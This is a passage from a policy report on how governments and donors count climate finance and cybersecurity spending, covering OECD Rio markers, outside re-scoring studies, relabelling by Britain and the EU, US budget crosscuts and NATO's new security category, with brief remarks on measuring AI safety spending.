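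Donors score each project 0, 1 or 2 on each marker. A 2 means climate was a "principal" aim and the donor would not have funded the project without it. A 1 means climate was a "significant" aim: the project had other main purposes, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate too. A 0 means the donor checked and found no real climate aim.

The score depends on the purpose written down beforehand, not on what the project achieves. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), the current handbook for people who report the scores, gives the example of a health programme. The programme qualifies for the adaptation marker if its documents describe preparing clinics for diseases that climate change will make more common, but not if they describe treating the same diseases without mentioning climate change.

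Officials told Development Initiatives that in most countries the staff who design a project score it first, and a separate team then checks some or all of the scores. The OECD can question a score but can't change it. The score applies to the whole project, however little of the cost has to do with climate. Donors therefore need a way to convert scores into amounts of money when they report to the UN.

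### One irrigation project, five amounts

Suppose a donor pays $100 million for an irrigation project. Its main purpose is to raise farmers' incomes, but $10 million of this pays for reservoirs to cope with the worse droughts that climate change will bring. The donor correctly scores the project 1 for adaptation. The table shows what different donors would report under the rules they described in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), which covers 30 donors and their data for 2021 and 2022.

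| Rule for a project scored 1 | Donors that use it | Reported, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole cost | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 100 |
| Count 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | 50 |
| Count 40% | European Union, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | 40 |
| Count 30% | Canada, New Zealand | 30 |
| Count the climate component | United Kingdom | 10 |

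Some donors make exceptions to these rules for particular agencies or kinds of project. If the project had been scored 2, nearly all donors that use a fixed percentage would have counted the full $100 million, and Switzerland would have counted $85 million. Raising the score from 1 to 2 therefore adds $60 million for a donor that uses the 40 percent rule, without any change to the reservoirs.

A fixed percentage can still give the right total if it is right on average. Suppose the donor funds a second $100 million project, with a $70 million climate component. Under the 40 percent rule, it reports $80 million for the two projects together, which is correct, because it overstates the first by $30 million and understates the second by the same amount. But donors don't seem to have measured the average. When Development Initiatives asked officials where their percentages came from, they commonly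 said the percentages were a reasonable approximation or in line with those of other donors.

Fixed percentages also reward small adjustments. A donor that adds a $1 million climate component to a $100 million irrigation project can report $40 million under the 40 percent rule, provided the component is enough to earn a score of 1. Under the British rule it can report only $1 million. But an official who must claim either 40 percent or nothing may be too embarrassed to claim anything for a trivial change. Counting by component also takes more work, and one official said that even thinking about the extra effort was tiring.

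Estimating the climate share of each project separately doesn't guarantee a careful figure either. France's main aid agency uses this method, but Development Initiatives found a French loan for a rapid bus system in Dar es Salaam that had a score of 1 and was apparently counted in full.

### What outsiders found when they checked

Several groups have rechecked the donors' claims. The political economists Axel and Katharina Michaelowa published an early and very large re-examination in 2011. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) summarised that work in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, then re-scored a full year of adaptation projects by hand. Hattle's *Climate Adaptation Finance*, written for the charity CARE, compiled detailed assessments of far fewer projects. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*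 (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2022) automated the checking with a language model, and Oxfam's *Unaccountable Adaptation* (2024) examines a single development bank.

| Study | How it chose projects | Who judged them, and from what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 636,962 aid activities of 21 donors, 1995 to 2008 | Keyword search of descriptions, refined by hand | Over 60% of activities that donors called climate-related did not qualify |
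| Weikmans and colleagues | All 5,200 projects that donors scored 1 or 2 for adaptation in 2012 | The researchers, from titles and short descriptions | 66% of projects had no explicit adaptation aim |
| Hattle | 112 projects from 2013 to 2017 in six countries, including the ten largest in each | Local civil-society groups and CARE, from project documents and local knowledge | 42% of the money over-reported |
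| Borst and colleagues | 46,280 projects that five large donors scored 1 or 2 for adaptation, 2010 to 2019 | A language model, from titles and descriptions | 75% of projects scored too high, or 32% after a correction |
| Oxfam | 15 Asian Development Bank projects, with 43% of its reported adaptation finance for 2021 and 2022 | Oxfam, in a detailed assessment | Potential over-reporting of 44% on average |

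The percentages can't be ranked against one another because some are shares of projects and others are shares of money. How much information the judges had matters even more.

When the Michaelowas first circulated their results, the OECD objected that keywords miss many kinds of climate work and that public project descriptions are often very short. It also complained that they gave a project costing a few thousand dollars the same weight as one costing over $100 million, and included years when scoring was voluntary. Weikmans and colleagues addressed most of these objections by reading every entry, counting money as well as projects, and using a year when donors had to report scores. The United States is missing from their analysis because it reported no scores that year.

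The researchers agreed that adaptation was an aim of only 1,317 of the 5,200 projects. Another 439 had descriptions too thin to judge. The rejected projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Donors had labeled projects worth $10.1 billion as adaptation, but the researchers could confirm only $2.35 billion. They thought donors had scored eight of the ten most expensive projects too high.

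The $10.1 billion is the full cost of the projects, and most donors would have reported only part of it to the UN. But even if every donor had counted only 40 percent of the cost of projects scored 1, the total would have been about $5.7 billion using the donors' scores and about $1.7 billion, or 70 percent less, using the researchers' scores.

The remaining objection is that officials may know more about a project than a two-line description includes. Weikmans and colleagues accepted this weakness but noted that some of the people who assign scores see no more than the public does. The OECD's rules also require the adaptation aim to be explicit in the project's documents, but those are longer than the database entry, so the aim could appear in them and be missing from the entry. The researchers therefore showed that outsiders couldn't confirm most of the claims, which doesn't prove that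 most of them were false.

### A closer look at fewer projects

The assessors whose work Hattle compiled could use project documents as well as the database. For each project, they checked whether the documents described a climate risk, stated an intention to address it, and linked the risk to the activities to be funded. They then estimated how much of the budget was really for adaptation. Donors had reported $6.2 billion for the 112 projects. The assessors judged that $2.6 billion of this was over-reported and that donors had missed $0.2 billion in the same projects.

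Some of the cases are hard to defend. Japan reported $432 million of adaptation finance for a bridge and an expressway in Vietnam, both intended to relieve traffic. In 2019 its aid agency confirmed to CARE that neither project targeted adaptation, but it did not commit to correcting the figures. The World Bank lent Nepal $500 million to rebuild homes after the 2015 earthquakes and reported $428 million of it as adaptation. Hattle calculated that this would mean spending about $500 on rebuilding each house and $3,000 on protecting it from the climate. Local researchers estimated the adaptation portion at $100 million.

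Japan and the World Bank accounted for 84 percent of the over-reported money. Over-reporting by the other donors came to about 25 percent of what they had claimed, or 15 percent after subtracting what they had under-reported. Seven of them, including the European Union, Germany and Sweden, claimed too little on balance.

This makes it risky to apply the 42 percent to the whole world. The sample deliberately included the largest projects in six countries, and its result depends heavily on how much Japan and the World Bank lent there. Hattle applied the figure globally as an illustration, which cut the OECD's estimate of adaptation finance for 2018 from $16.8 billion to $9.7 billion. Allowing for under-reporting as well would raise the corrected figure to a little over $10 billion.

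CARE and Oxfam, which made the assessments, weren't neutral either, since both campaign for more climate aid. Their assessors also had to make difficult estimates. For a World Bank programme of food and cash transfers in Ethiopia, they counted $206 million of the reported $313 million as climate finance, although only about $17 million had a stated long-term purpose. A stricter assessor could have counted much less.

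The Asian Development Bank is supposed to count only the extra cost of adaptation in each project, much as the British rule does with the reservoirs. If Oxfam is right, counting by component can still produce errors about as large as those in CARE's sample. But the 44 percent is an average for 15 projects, and Oxfam calls the over-reporting "potential".

### From 75 percent to 32

Borst and colleagues tried to combine the breadth of the 2012 re-scoring with the depth of CARE's assessments. They trained their language model on 4,757 of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues had scored by hand, to predict the scores from each project's title and description. In tests it matched the hand scores about 90 percent of the time, but it was much less reliable at recognising projects that deserved a 1.

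They then applied the model to projects from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It scored 75 percent of the projects lower than the donor had. The researchers expected this figure to be too high because the model had learned from people who saw only short descriptions, so they corrected it using 117 projects that CARE's experts had re-scored.

Let W mean that the model flags a project as over-reported, and C that CARE's experts would flag it. The probability that both flag it can be written in two ways, as P(C) × P(W given C) or as P(W) × P(C given W). Setting these equal gives

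P(C) = P(W) × P(C given W) / P(W given C)

The fraction was about 0.43 in CARE's sample, and 0.43 times 75 percent is 32 percent. The range is wide, from 20 to 48 percent, because the correction is based on only 117 projects.

In CARE's sample, the model flagged 54 percent of the projects and the experts flagged 22 percent, about 0.4 times as many. The correction by Borst and colleagues in effect assumes that people with full documents would clear a similar proportion of the projects the model flagged everywhere. That may not hold, because CARE's sample leaned towards large projects in six countries. Still, 32 percent is a better estimate of how many scores were too high than 75 percent.

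CARE's experts objected to the scores of 22 percent of projects but to 42 percent of the money. The samples differ slightly, but both figures can be right. A donor that correctly gives the irrigation project a score of 1 still overstates its adaptation finance by $90 million if it counts the whole $100 million. A few very large errors also raise the share of money more than the share of projects.

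### "New and additional" to what?

Even a perfect count of climate finance would not show how much of it was new. In Copenhagen rich countries promised "new and additional" resources, but they set no baseline. Suppose a donor gave $10 billion of aid in 2009, including $1 billion for climate, and now gives $12 billion, including $4 billion for climate. If the baseline is its earlier climate spending, $3 billion is new, but if the baseline is its total earlier aid, only $2 billion is new, because aid for everything else has fallen from $9 billion to $8 billion. If the donor had already promised to raise its aid by $2 billion for other reasons, perhaps none of it is new.

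Many developing countries, including Kenya, want climate finance to be separate from aid, but nearly all public climate finance from individual donor countries comes out of aid budgets. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated that at least a third of the new public climate money in 2022 came from existing aid budgets, according to Gibson, in *How climate finance to help poor countries became a global shell game*. Some of it had moved to climate projects at the expense of other work, but often donors had only relabelled existing spending, which paid for no additional climate work.

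Development Initiatives looked for signs of relabelling in the scores. Between 2009 and 2021, aid from individual countries for projects scored 2 rose by 195 percent, roughly in line with aid as a whole, while aid for projects scored 1 rose by 1,010 percent. *Study highlights rise in 'climate finance' for non-climate projects* (Merrick, 2024) reports the latter as a rise from $0.67 billion to $7.49 billion, amounts that seem to count 40 percent of each project's cost. Projects scored 1 supplied almost 40 percent of bilateral climate finance by 2021, up from under 26 percent in 2016.

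By the OECD's definition, these projects would have gone ahead anyway. The climate money in them still had some value, because without it the farmers might have got their irrigation but not the reservoirs. The tenfold rise also has a less suspicious explanation. Donors had not checked $37.4 billion of their aid for climate aims in 2009, but by 2021 that amount had fallen to $4 billion. One unchecked project from 2009 was for replanting forests in Rwanda to supply renewable energy.

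Bilateral climate finance appears to have risen about fivefold, from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022. If the unchecked aid had the same mix of scores as the rest, it rose from $8.9 billion to $24.1 billion, or just under threefold. Donors' better record-keeping made the later figures more accurate but exaggerated the increase.

### How Britain changed the count

Britain had promised to double its climate finance, to £11.6 billion over the five years to March 2026. In 2023, with much of the money still unspent, the government widened what it counted as climate finance. It began to include a share of its general funding for development banks, which added about £740 million, according to Carbon Brief's *UK ‘double counting’ £500m of aid for war-torn countries as climate finance*. Officials also searched existing aid programmes for spending they could include. *UK aid’s international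 climate finance commitments*, a review by the aid watchdog ICAI, cites an internal government document that put the gain at £215 million.

Together, the changes added £1.724 billion, none of which was extra money for recipient countries (ICAI's *UK’s £11.6bn climate finance commitment at risk as aid resources stretched* (2024)). ICAI concluded that the government needed the changes to meet its pledge, and that it had in essence "moved the goalposts".

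A promise to double spending to £11.6 billion implies a starting point of £5.8 billion. A government that reported exactly £11.6 billion under the new rules would have reported just under £9.9 billion under the old ones, an increase of 70 percent instead of 100. Carbon Brief's *UK ‘adds’ £450m to its climate-finance spending by changing definition* makes the same objection, that the target and the starting point are no longer measured in the same way.

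The new rules may describe Britain's spending at least as accurately as the old ones. Other observers had regarded Britain as cautious in what it counted, and development banks do use some of their general funding for climate projects. But the government would have needed to recalculate the £5.8 billion under the new rules too in order to claim that it had doubled its spending.

British officials had been labelling projects as climate finance more readily even before 2023. Development Initiatives trained a language model on the projects that the foreign ministry labelled as climate finance in 2022 and applied it to earlier years. The ministry had labelled 85 percent of the projects that the model picked out for 2022, but only 56 percent of those picked out for 2011, which suggests that officials had once left out many projects they would now include. By a constant standard, the ministry's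 climate finance had grown by 7 percent since 2016, not by the 34 percent in the official figures.

Borst and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend, with Britain's rate of over-scoring, before correction, falling from 73 percent in 2010 to 46 percent in 2019. Both results can be true, because officials could have labelled more projects each year while also explaining each one's link to adaptation more clearly.

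### The European Union's missing third

The European Union promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission announced that it had met this target by spending €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimates that this figure was at least €72 billion too high. *EU Missed Climate Spending Target Despite Claiming It Was Met* (Abnett, 2022) reports that the corrected total of about €144 billion was 13 percent of the budget.

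The Commission had adapted its method from the OECD's markers, assigning fixed percentages to whole areas of spending. Most of the overstatement, almost €60 billion, came from farm spending, according to Simon (2022), in *EU spending on climate action ‘overstated’ by €72 billion, auditors say*. For a budget as large as Europe's farm subsidies, one generous percentage can determine whether the EU meets its overall climate spending target.

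The auditors also examined 24 projects from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, and judged the percentages for nine of them unreasonable because the link to climate was weaker than claimed. They found similar projects with different percentages. Anyone sorting AI research into safety and capability would face the same kind of decision.

### Error, differing rules and intent

Some of the overstatement was clearly a mistake. Weikmans and colleagues sorted the projects by type, apparently counting only those that had failed their test, and found that 56 percent were environmental projects with no adaptation component and 14 percent were about cutting emissions. People who confuse adaptation with environmental work in general will make that mistake without meaning to deceive. Borst and colleagues found that France had used the same description for 36 projects in 2014, half of which were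 scored 1 and half 2.

Honest errors should go in both directions, but in CARE's sample over-reporting exceeded under-reporting by thirteen to one. The design of these studies explains part of the imbalance. Most of them started from projects that donors had already labelled as climate-related, so they could not find adaptation projects that donors had missed. An official Danish review did find errors of both kinds. Reviewers disagreed with the marker on more than half of Denmark's climate aid commitments between 2016 and 2018, and some projects lacked a climate label they should have had.

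Differences between donors' rules explain a good deal more of the overstatement. During the period CARE studied, Japan counted the full cost of projects scored 1, as four smaller donors still do. Hattle estimated that if Japan had counted 40 percent of the cost, it would have reported up to $6.6 billion less adaptation finance worldwide over five years. Japan followed its own stated rule, but that rule was bound to overstate adaptation finance in mixed projects.

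Donors also interpret the same scores differently. From 2013 to 2016, Sweden scored its general funding for the International Union for Conservation of Nature as 2 for adaptation, Denmark scored its contribution as 1, and Japan scored its as 0. Japan gave the lowest score here even though its overall totals are inflated.

Intent is much harder to establish. The Michaelowas found that over-coding was related to political pressure on governments to show that they were acting on climate change, measured for example by the strength of green parties in parliament and by press coverage of climate talks. That is a reason to suspect more than carelessness, but officials under pressure can give doubtful projects the benefit of the doubt without falsifying any records. Borst and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether poor standards, failure to follow them or incentives were to blame.

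In particular cases there is better evidence about whether the overstatement was deliberate. Leaving the figures unchanged was no longer an innocent error once Japan's aid agency had confirmed that the bridge and the expressway were not adaptation projects. Britain's government deliberately changed its rules and knew how much the changes would add to its total. But it relabelled spending openly enough for a watchdog to measure the effect, and it had an argument for each change.

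Counting too high a percentage of thousands of legitimate projects as climate finance can inflate the total far more than counting projects that have little to do with climate change. Gibson recounts that Reuters reviewed documents from 27 countries and found at least $3 billion of climate finance for projects with little or no connection to climate change, including a coal plant and a film. Italy had counted $4.7 million for helping a chocolate and ice cream company expand into Asia. Those sums are small beside a goal of $100 billion a year.

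### The donors' defence

Donors and the OECD have a reasonable answer to many of these criticisms: the markers were never meant to count money. The OECD handbook still calls the data "descriptive rather than quantitative". If a ministry wants to know whether its farming projects now take drought into account, a score of 1 is useful even if only a tenth of the budget pays for reservoirs. A project can also properly score 2 for both adaptation and biodiversity. Double counting begins when somebody adds up the money under each marker without subtracting the overlap.

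Officials can also point out that development and adaptation overlap. A family with savings and a solid house will cope better with a flood, whether or not the aid project that helped them mentioned climate change. Several officials told Development Initiatives that their checking teams sat outside the ministries and so were fairly free of political pressure. Development Initiatives thought the officials it interviewed were acting in good faith, and it blamed the rules instead. The Danish review supports that view because it found that Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance, even though reviewers disagreed with many of the results.

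This is a good defence of the markers and the people who apply them, but a weaker one of the governments, which chose to use the scores to report on a financial promise. They also knew about the problem. In 2013 the OECD's own staff found that descriptions of projects scored 1 seldom made the adaptation aim explicit, although the rules required this.

### Reforms up to 2026

The clearest improvement came when Japan began counting 50 percent of the cost of a project scored 1, instead of all of it. This would halve the amount it reports for the irrigation project to $50 million, which is still five times the cost of the climate component. Donors have also become more open about the percentages they use, with 30 answering the OECD's survey in 2024, up from 11 in 2018. Outsiders can now recalculate many of the totals under a different rule as a result.

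Scoring has also become more consistent. The OECD publishes a table of suggested scores for each type of project, holds workshops and questions donors about unusual entries. Development Initiatives found that the share of aid whose score matched the OECD's suggestion rose between 2010 and 2022, from 50 to 74 percent for mitigation and from 42 to 70 percent for adaptation. Much of the gain came in 2011, perhaps because donors had only recently begun using the markers to track progress towards climate finance goals. For Japan, the mitigation figure rose from about 43 to 74 percent in 2022 alone.

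Matching a table doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Borst and colleagues' uncorrected rate fell from 77 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2019, but the change was within their margin of uncertainty. Over the same period, the typical description grew from 231 to 345 characters, and their model's results matched donors' more often when descriptions were longer. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better-written descriptions.

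The 2026 handbook could strengthen that effect. It tells donors to give a 0 to projects that only avoid doing harm or follow local environmental law. Its example of a superficial climate measure is greening a school's roof during a refit. The OECD now flags projects whose titles and descriptions show no clear link to an environmental aim and sends them back to the donor. The donor can then lower the score or rewrite the description, but only lowering the score makes the total more accurate. The handbook encourages donors to link to fuller documents but doesn't require it.

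Other weaknesses remain. Since 2018 the OECD has required donor countries to count only the subsidy in an aid loan, but Hattle noted in 2021 that UN rules still let them report the full amount and that development banks were exempt from the OECD's rule. In the OECD's 2024 survey, twelve donors reported to the UN what they had paid out, six reported what they had committed, and seven mostly used a mixture. European auditors warned that most of the problems they had found would continue in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to EUbusiness.

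No independent body has the power to correct a donor's figures. Weikmans and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a project should count as climate finance only if the donor, the recipient country and an international committee all agreed. In 2024 Development Initiatives was still asking for UN reviewers to check the climate relevance of a sample of projects. It had also found that rich countries considered a common definition of climate finance unnecessary, and several said they would not adopt one.

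In 2024 governments agreed on a larger goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. *Reframing misleading narratives around Adaptation Finance* (Mughogho and Robertson, 2025) points out that they again left it unclear which money counts. The OECD's final report on the old goal is due in 2027, according to IISD. It will cover the years up to 2025, but without a constant definition it can't show how much of the increase since 2009 was new money.

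## What cybersecurity budgets show about self-reported totals

American government agencies decide for themselves which of their spending to report as cybersecurity, much as donors do with climate finance. Donors have a public target to reach, but the agencies have no comparable one, so they have less reason to apply the label too broadly. The agencies' figures are still unreliable, mostly for more mundane reasons.

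### How the American total is made

The US government publishes a crosscut for cybersecurity, which is a total of spending for one purpose across many agencies' budgets. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, issues guidance on what to report. Each agency then classifies its own spending, and OMB adds up the results. Congress made this analysis a required part of the budget in 2017.

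OMB's *Cybersecurity Funding*, a chapter of the fiscal 2019 budget, gives the fullest description of the method. OMB asked each agency's heads of finance, technology and information security to coordinate their answers. It then compared those answers with the agency's earlier ones and with a separate list of technology investments that the agency also supplied. This could expose an agency that had given two different figures for the same work, but probably not one that had mislabelled a project in both places. The list also left out security spending outside technology.

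The 2019 total was $15.0 billion, of which $8.5 billion was for the Defense Department and about $6.5 billion for 76 civilian agencies. It included research, technical standards and the investigation of computer crime as well as the protection of the government's own networks, but left out some sensitive work. The latest request, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, is about $12.2 billion, according to GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis for government contractors. That figure covers only civilian agencies, so the drop from $15.0 billion doesn't mean that spending fell.

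Even over a single year, whether the budget rises or falls depends on the baseline. The 2027 request is 4 percent higher than the $11.7 billion originally requested for 2026, but 2 percent lower than the $12.5 billion that officials later estimated for that year. The 2025 figure fell from $13.0 billion in the original request to $12.6 billion a year later and $12.3 billion a year after that. Such revisions are normal, since Congress changes budgets and projects slip, but they let people choose the comparison that suits them.

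### A definition that few outsiders can see

The Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on Federal Cybersecurity Spending* (February 2016) found that official guidance neither required agencies to use consistent methods nor gave them a common definition of cybersecurity. The Energy Department counted both the protection of its own computers and its work to protect the electricity grid. The Department of Homeland Security described its cybersecurity activities but gave no overall total. The researchers thought the government-wide figure might be "more of a curiosity" than a useful guide to policy.

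They also couldn't tell how the Obama administration had calculated its request of $19 billion for fiscal 2017. OMB's 2019 chapter later put the actual figure for 2017 at $13.2 billion. Defense received slightly more than requested, so the whole gap was on the civilian side, which received $5.9 billion of the roughly $12.3 billion requested. Congress may have refused some of the money, but cutting half would have been drastic, so officials had probably also changed what they counted.

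Part of the 2016 criticism is now out of date. In its budget notes for 2027, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports cybersecurity activities "as defined by the OMB Budget Data Request", so agencies now work from a central definition. They also sort their spending under shared headings, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them.

But OMB has been publishing less about its method. OMB's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024), the chapter for fiscal 2025, has detailed tables but doesn't explain how OMB collected or checked the figures. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026* (2025) noted that OMB released the 2026 table without the usual discussion. OMB's *Management* (2026), the chapter for 2027, merely lists the table's title.

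Agencies may also use the shared headings differently. In the 2025 request, the large civilian agencies together put 10 percent of their cybersecurity spending under "Protect", while USDA put 30 percent of its actual spending for that year under the same heading. USDA may do more protective work than other agencies, or its staff may interpret the word more broadly.

Some entries don't look like measurements. The USDA's Agricultural Research Service reported exactly $2,812,000 for both 2024 and 2025 and expects the same for the next two years. Between 2024 and 2025, its spending on governance rose by $51,000 and its spending on protection fell by the same amount. These numbers look like a set sum that somebody divides among the headings each year, although a bureau with a fixed security budget could also report them honestly.

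### Counting the people

Even staff totals, which ought to be easier to compile than spending totals, can be unreliable. For *Cyber Workforce* (September 2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 23 civilian agencies about their cyber staff. The agencies reported at least 63,934 federal employees and 4,151 contractor staff, at a combined cost of $14.6 billion a year. GAO judged these figures incomplete and unreliable.

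Dividing the costs by the headcounts shows how incomplete the figures are. The average is about $147,000 per federal employee, which is plausible, but almost $1.3 million per contractor. Some agencies knew what they had paid contractors but not how many people had done the work. The Department of Education, for example, reported a cost without a headcount, and that cost included administration and other services it couldn't separate out.

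Of the 23 agencies, 22 had only partial data on contractors or none, and 19 had no documented process for checking the quality of their data. Seventeen had no set threshold for deciding who counts as cyber staff. Among agencies that had thresholds, the levels differed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included employees who spent at least 10 percent of their time on cyber work, while the State Department required 25 percent, so an engineer who spends 15 percent of the week on security would count only at the EPA.

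Most of the errors GAO described made the totals too low. USDA reported 89 percent fewer cyber staff than the government's central personnel office had on record for it. NASA counted only the staff of one division. Homeland Security coded 688 of its technology specialists as doing no technology or cyber work. Across all the agencies, a public database of technology spending showed contractor labour costs $23.9 billion higher than the $5.2 billion the agencies reported to GAO, though the two sources may not cover exactly the same work.

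The $14.6 billion can't be compared with the crosscut either, because GAO used the government's definition of cyber staff, which includes people who do ordinary technology work. The cost of staff under that definition therefore exceeds the $11.8 billion that OMB gave as the total for civilian cybersecurity spending in fiscal 2024.

Most agencies were confident in their figures for employees. The Energy Department could not report on its contractors and doubted that collecting the data by hand would produce anything valuable. Without that data Congress has no total, though the department's view may be sensible for managers who have other work to do. GAO made four recommendations to the White House's cyber director. All four were still open in April 2026, and the director's office had not yet identified any steps it had taken (GAO).

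Agencies can correct their records when auditors point to specific errors. In 2019 GAO found that 22 agencies had probably miscoded 15,779 technology jobs, and all 22 have since carried out its recommendations to review the codes. The 688 miscoded staff at Homeland Security suggest that codes don't stay accurate after a single review.

### Three Pentagon totals in two months

In February and March 2011, the Defense Department gave Congress three estimates of its cybersecurity budget for the following fiscal year: $2.3 billion, $2.8 billion and $3.2 billion. GAO's *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011) found that each included different activities. According to the Benton Institute's *Auditors*, the department first raised its figure after a trade publication asked why the Air Force alone was requesting $4.6 billion.

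The department had no agreed definition for budget purposes. None of its three totals covered the full cost of attacking or spying on other countries' networks, which was funded mainly from secret budgets. The $2.8 billion total also left out the new US Cyber Command, because officials had not coded its funding as "information assurance", the older term on which the figures were based. Some budget lines mixed cyber work with other work. Only one of the four military services, the Army, could supply an estimate it believed was complete.

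The total had risen by 39 percent in two months without any new spending. Officials seem to have been correcting an incomplete count, but if they had presented the rise as growth, it would have been relabelling. The Defense Department agreed with the aim of GAO's recommendation to settle on common definitions, but gave no date. Its entry in the 2019 crosscut was $8.5 billion, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase since 2011 was new money without knowing how the definition had changed. The recent public tables leave the department out.

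### What Britain's cyber money paid for

*Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019), a report by the UK Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, gives a clearer example of money being budgeted for one purpose and used for another. The programme had a budget of about £1.3 billion over five years. In the first two years, the Treasury lent or transferred £169 million of it to other work, which was 37 percent of the money planned for those years.

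The largest part, £100 million, was a loan for counter-terrorism that was expected to be repaid by 2021. The other £69 million would not be repaid. Of this, £35 million went to Foxhound, a secure computer network for government departments, and £34 million to Verify, a troubled service that let people prove their identity online. The programme's official funding total of £1,287 million still included the £69 million, so about 5 percent of the headline budget went to projects that the programme was never meant to fund.

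Whether this was relabelling depends on the project. A secure network is cybersecurity under most definitions, and the National Audit Office accepted that all of the transfers helped cyber or wider national security. Verify is harder to justify as cybersecurity spending, because it was an existing project with its own purpose and the transfer changed which budget paid for it. Meanwhile, the programme had to delay some of its own work, including research into cyber threats.

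It was easy to divert money from the cyber programme because officials had never written an overall business case for it. The Treasury had set the budget before the government finished the strategy it was meant to fund, so nobody could show what would be lost if some of the money went elsewhere. In 2018 the Treasury asked for up to £10 million more for Verify. While officials argued about it, at least four departments delayed or reduced their cyber work.

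Auditors could trace these transfers because the programme had a separate budget. But its routine financial reports covered only broad categories, so the National Audit Office had difficulty working out exactly what departments had spent on each activity. The programme's managers also required departments to spend 2 to 10 percent of their funding on measuring performance, but did not check whether they did.

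### NATO's loosely defined 1.5 percent

In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, for which NATO has an agreed definition. Up to 1.5 percent is for a new category of wider security, which includes protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. Governments could easily fill this new category by relabelling existing spending. Cyber defence can fall into either category, since The Record expected military cyber commands to count as core defence.

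In the Atlantic Council's *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025), three fellows of the think tank pointed out that NATO's agreement included no definitions or reporting standards for the wider category of spending. They feared that governments would relabel civilian programmes to fill it. For example, the fellows would let a government count the cost of strengthening civilian infrastructure to carry heavy armour, but not the entire cost of a new high-speed railway.

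The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* puts 1.5 percent of NATO members' combined GDP at about $825 billion. It also argues that private spending to protect infrastructure should count toward the pledge, because companies own so much of that infrastructure. There is a good case for that, but a government could then move closer to the target by collecting figures from its electricity companies, without spending more itself.

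Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) judged NATO's four-page explanation of the category vague. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, noted in July that NATO's official spending figures did not cover progress towards the 1.5 percent target. The members will not formally review the balance of their spending until 2029, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Critics have described how governments could relabel spending but have not yet documented a case.

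### Mostly inconsistency, with little proven relabelling

Nearly all the documented problems in these cybersecurity budgets are inconsistent definitions and missing data. The only money that clearly resembles relabelled spending is part of Britain's £69 million, and the strongest example is the £34 million for Verify. The Pentagon changed its count without claiming that spending had grown, and the agencies GAO reviewed mostly reported too few staff.

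Relabelling could still be common. Researchers have re-scored thousands of climate aid projects, but nobody seems to have done the same for cybersecurity spending. GAO examined whether agencies had complete and well-checked staff data, and the Congressional Research Service compared the agencies' methods. Neither checked a sample of projects to see whether each deserved its label, so an agency that described an ordinary software upgrade as cybersecurity could easily have escaped notice.

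Incentives probably explain some of the difference too. An American agency that undercounts its cyber staff loses little. The British transfers happened when a labelled budget had money that other projects needed, and climate donors inflated their totals when they had a promise to keep. AI companies that publish voluntary safety figures fall somewhere between these cases, but a compute floor would put them much closer to the climate donors.

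People can also overrate their own work when no money depends on it. In a government programme, British departments assessed the security of 72 important computer systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) reports that the results showed departments had largely overestimated how well they could withstand an attack.

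### When security is part of the system

Even careful agencies struggle to estimate the cost of security that they don't buy separately. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the same security spending protected both the systems that ran the department and those that delivered benefits to veterans. The Congressional Research Service found no way to separate spending on one from spending on the other in public documents.

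Suppose an agency spends $50 million to replace an old payments system. That includes $3 million for security software and outside testing, and $20 million for developers, who spend 15 percent of their time on logins, encryption and removing flaws. Security cost $3 million if the agency counts only the separate purchases, or $6 million if it adds the developers' time on security. If it replaced the old system mainly because attackers could break into it, someone could argue for the full $50 million. In principle, the right figure is the extra cost compared with an identical system that has no security, but nobody knows what that system would cost because no sensible agency would build it.

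The British government avoided the question in 2021 by announcing £2.6 billion for cybersecurity and "legacy" technology together. Replacing old computers makes a department safer, but it also makes its services faster and cheaper to run, and the combined figure doesn't show how much was for security. The announcement also included £1.6 billion for departments, but a review in January 2023 concluded that they had been allocated only £1.3 billion.

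Good design can make security spending look smaller. Hackers attacked the British Library in October 2023, and past under-investment in its technology made the damage worse. The library put the directly attributable cost at £600,000 by March 2024 and expected the final bill to be many times higher. Repairs after an attack are easy to label as cybersecurity. If the library had built safer systems years earlier, it would have recorded much of the cost under its ordinary technology budget.

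The same difficulty affects some AI safety work, though there is little direct evidence of how much. A team that tests finished models has its own staff and chips, so a company can work out what it spends on that team, much as an agency can for security software. But developers also make models safer while building them, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or choosing a design that is easier to inspect. People whose main job is something else do much of this work in small amounts of their time.

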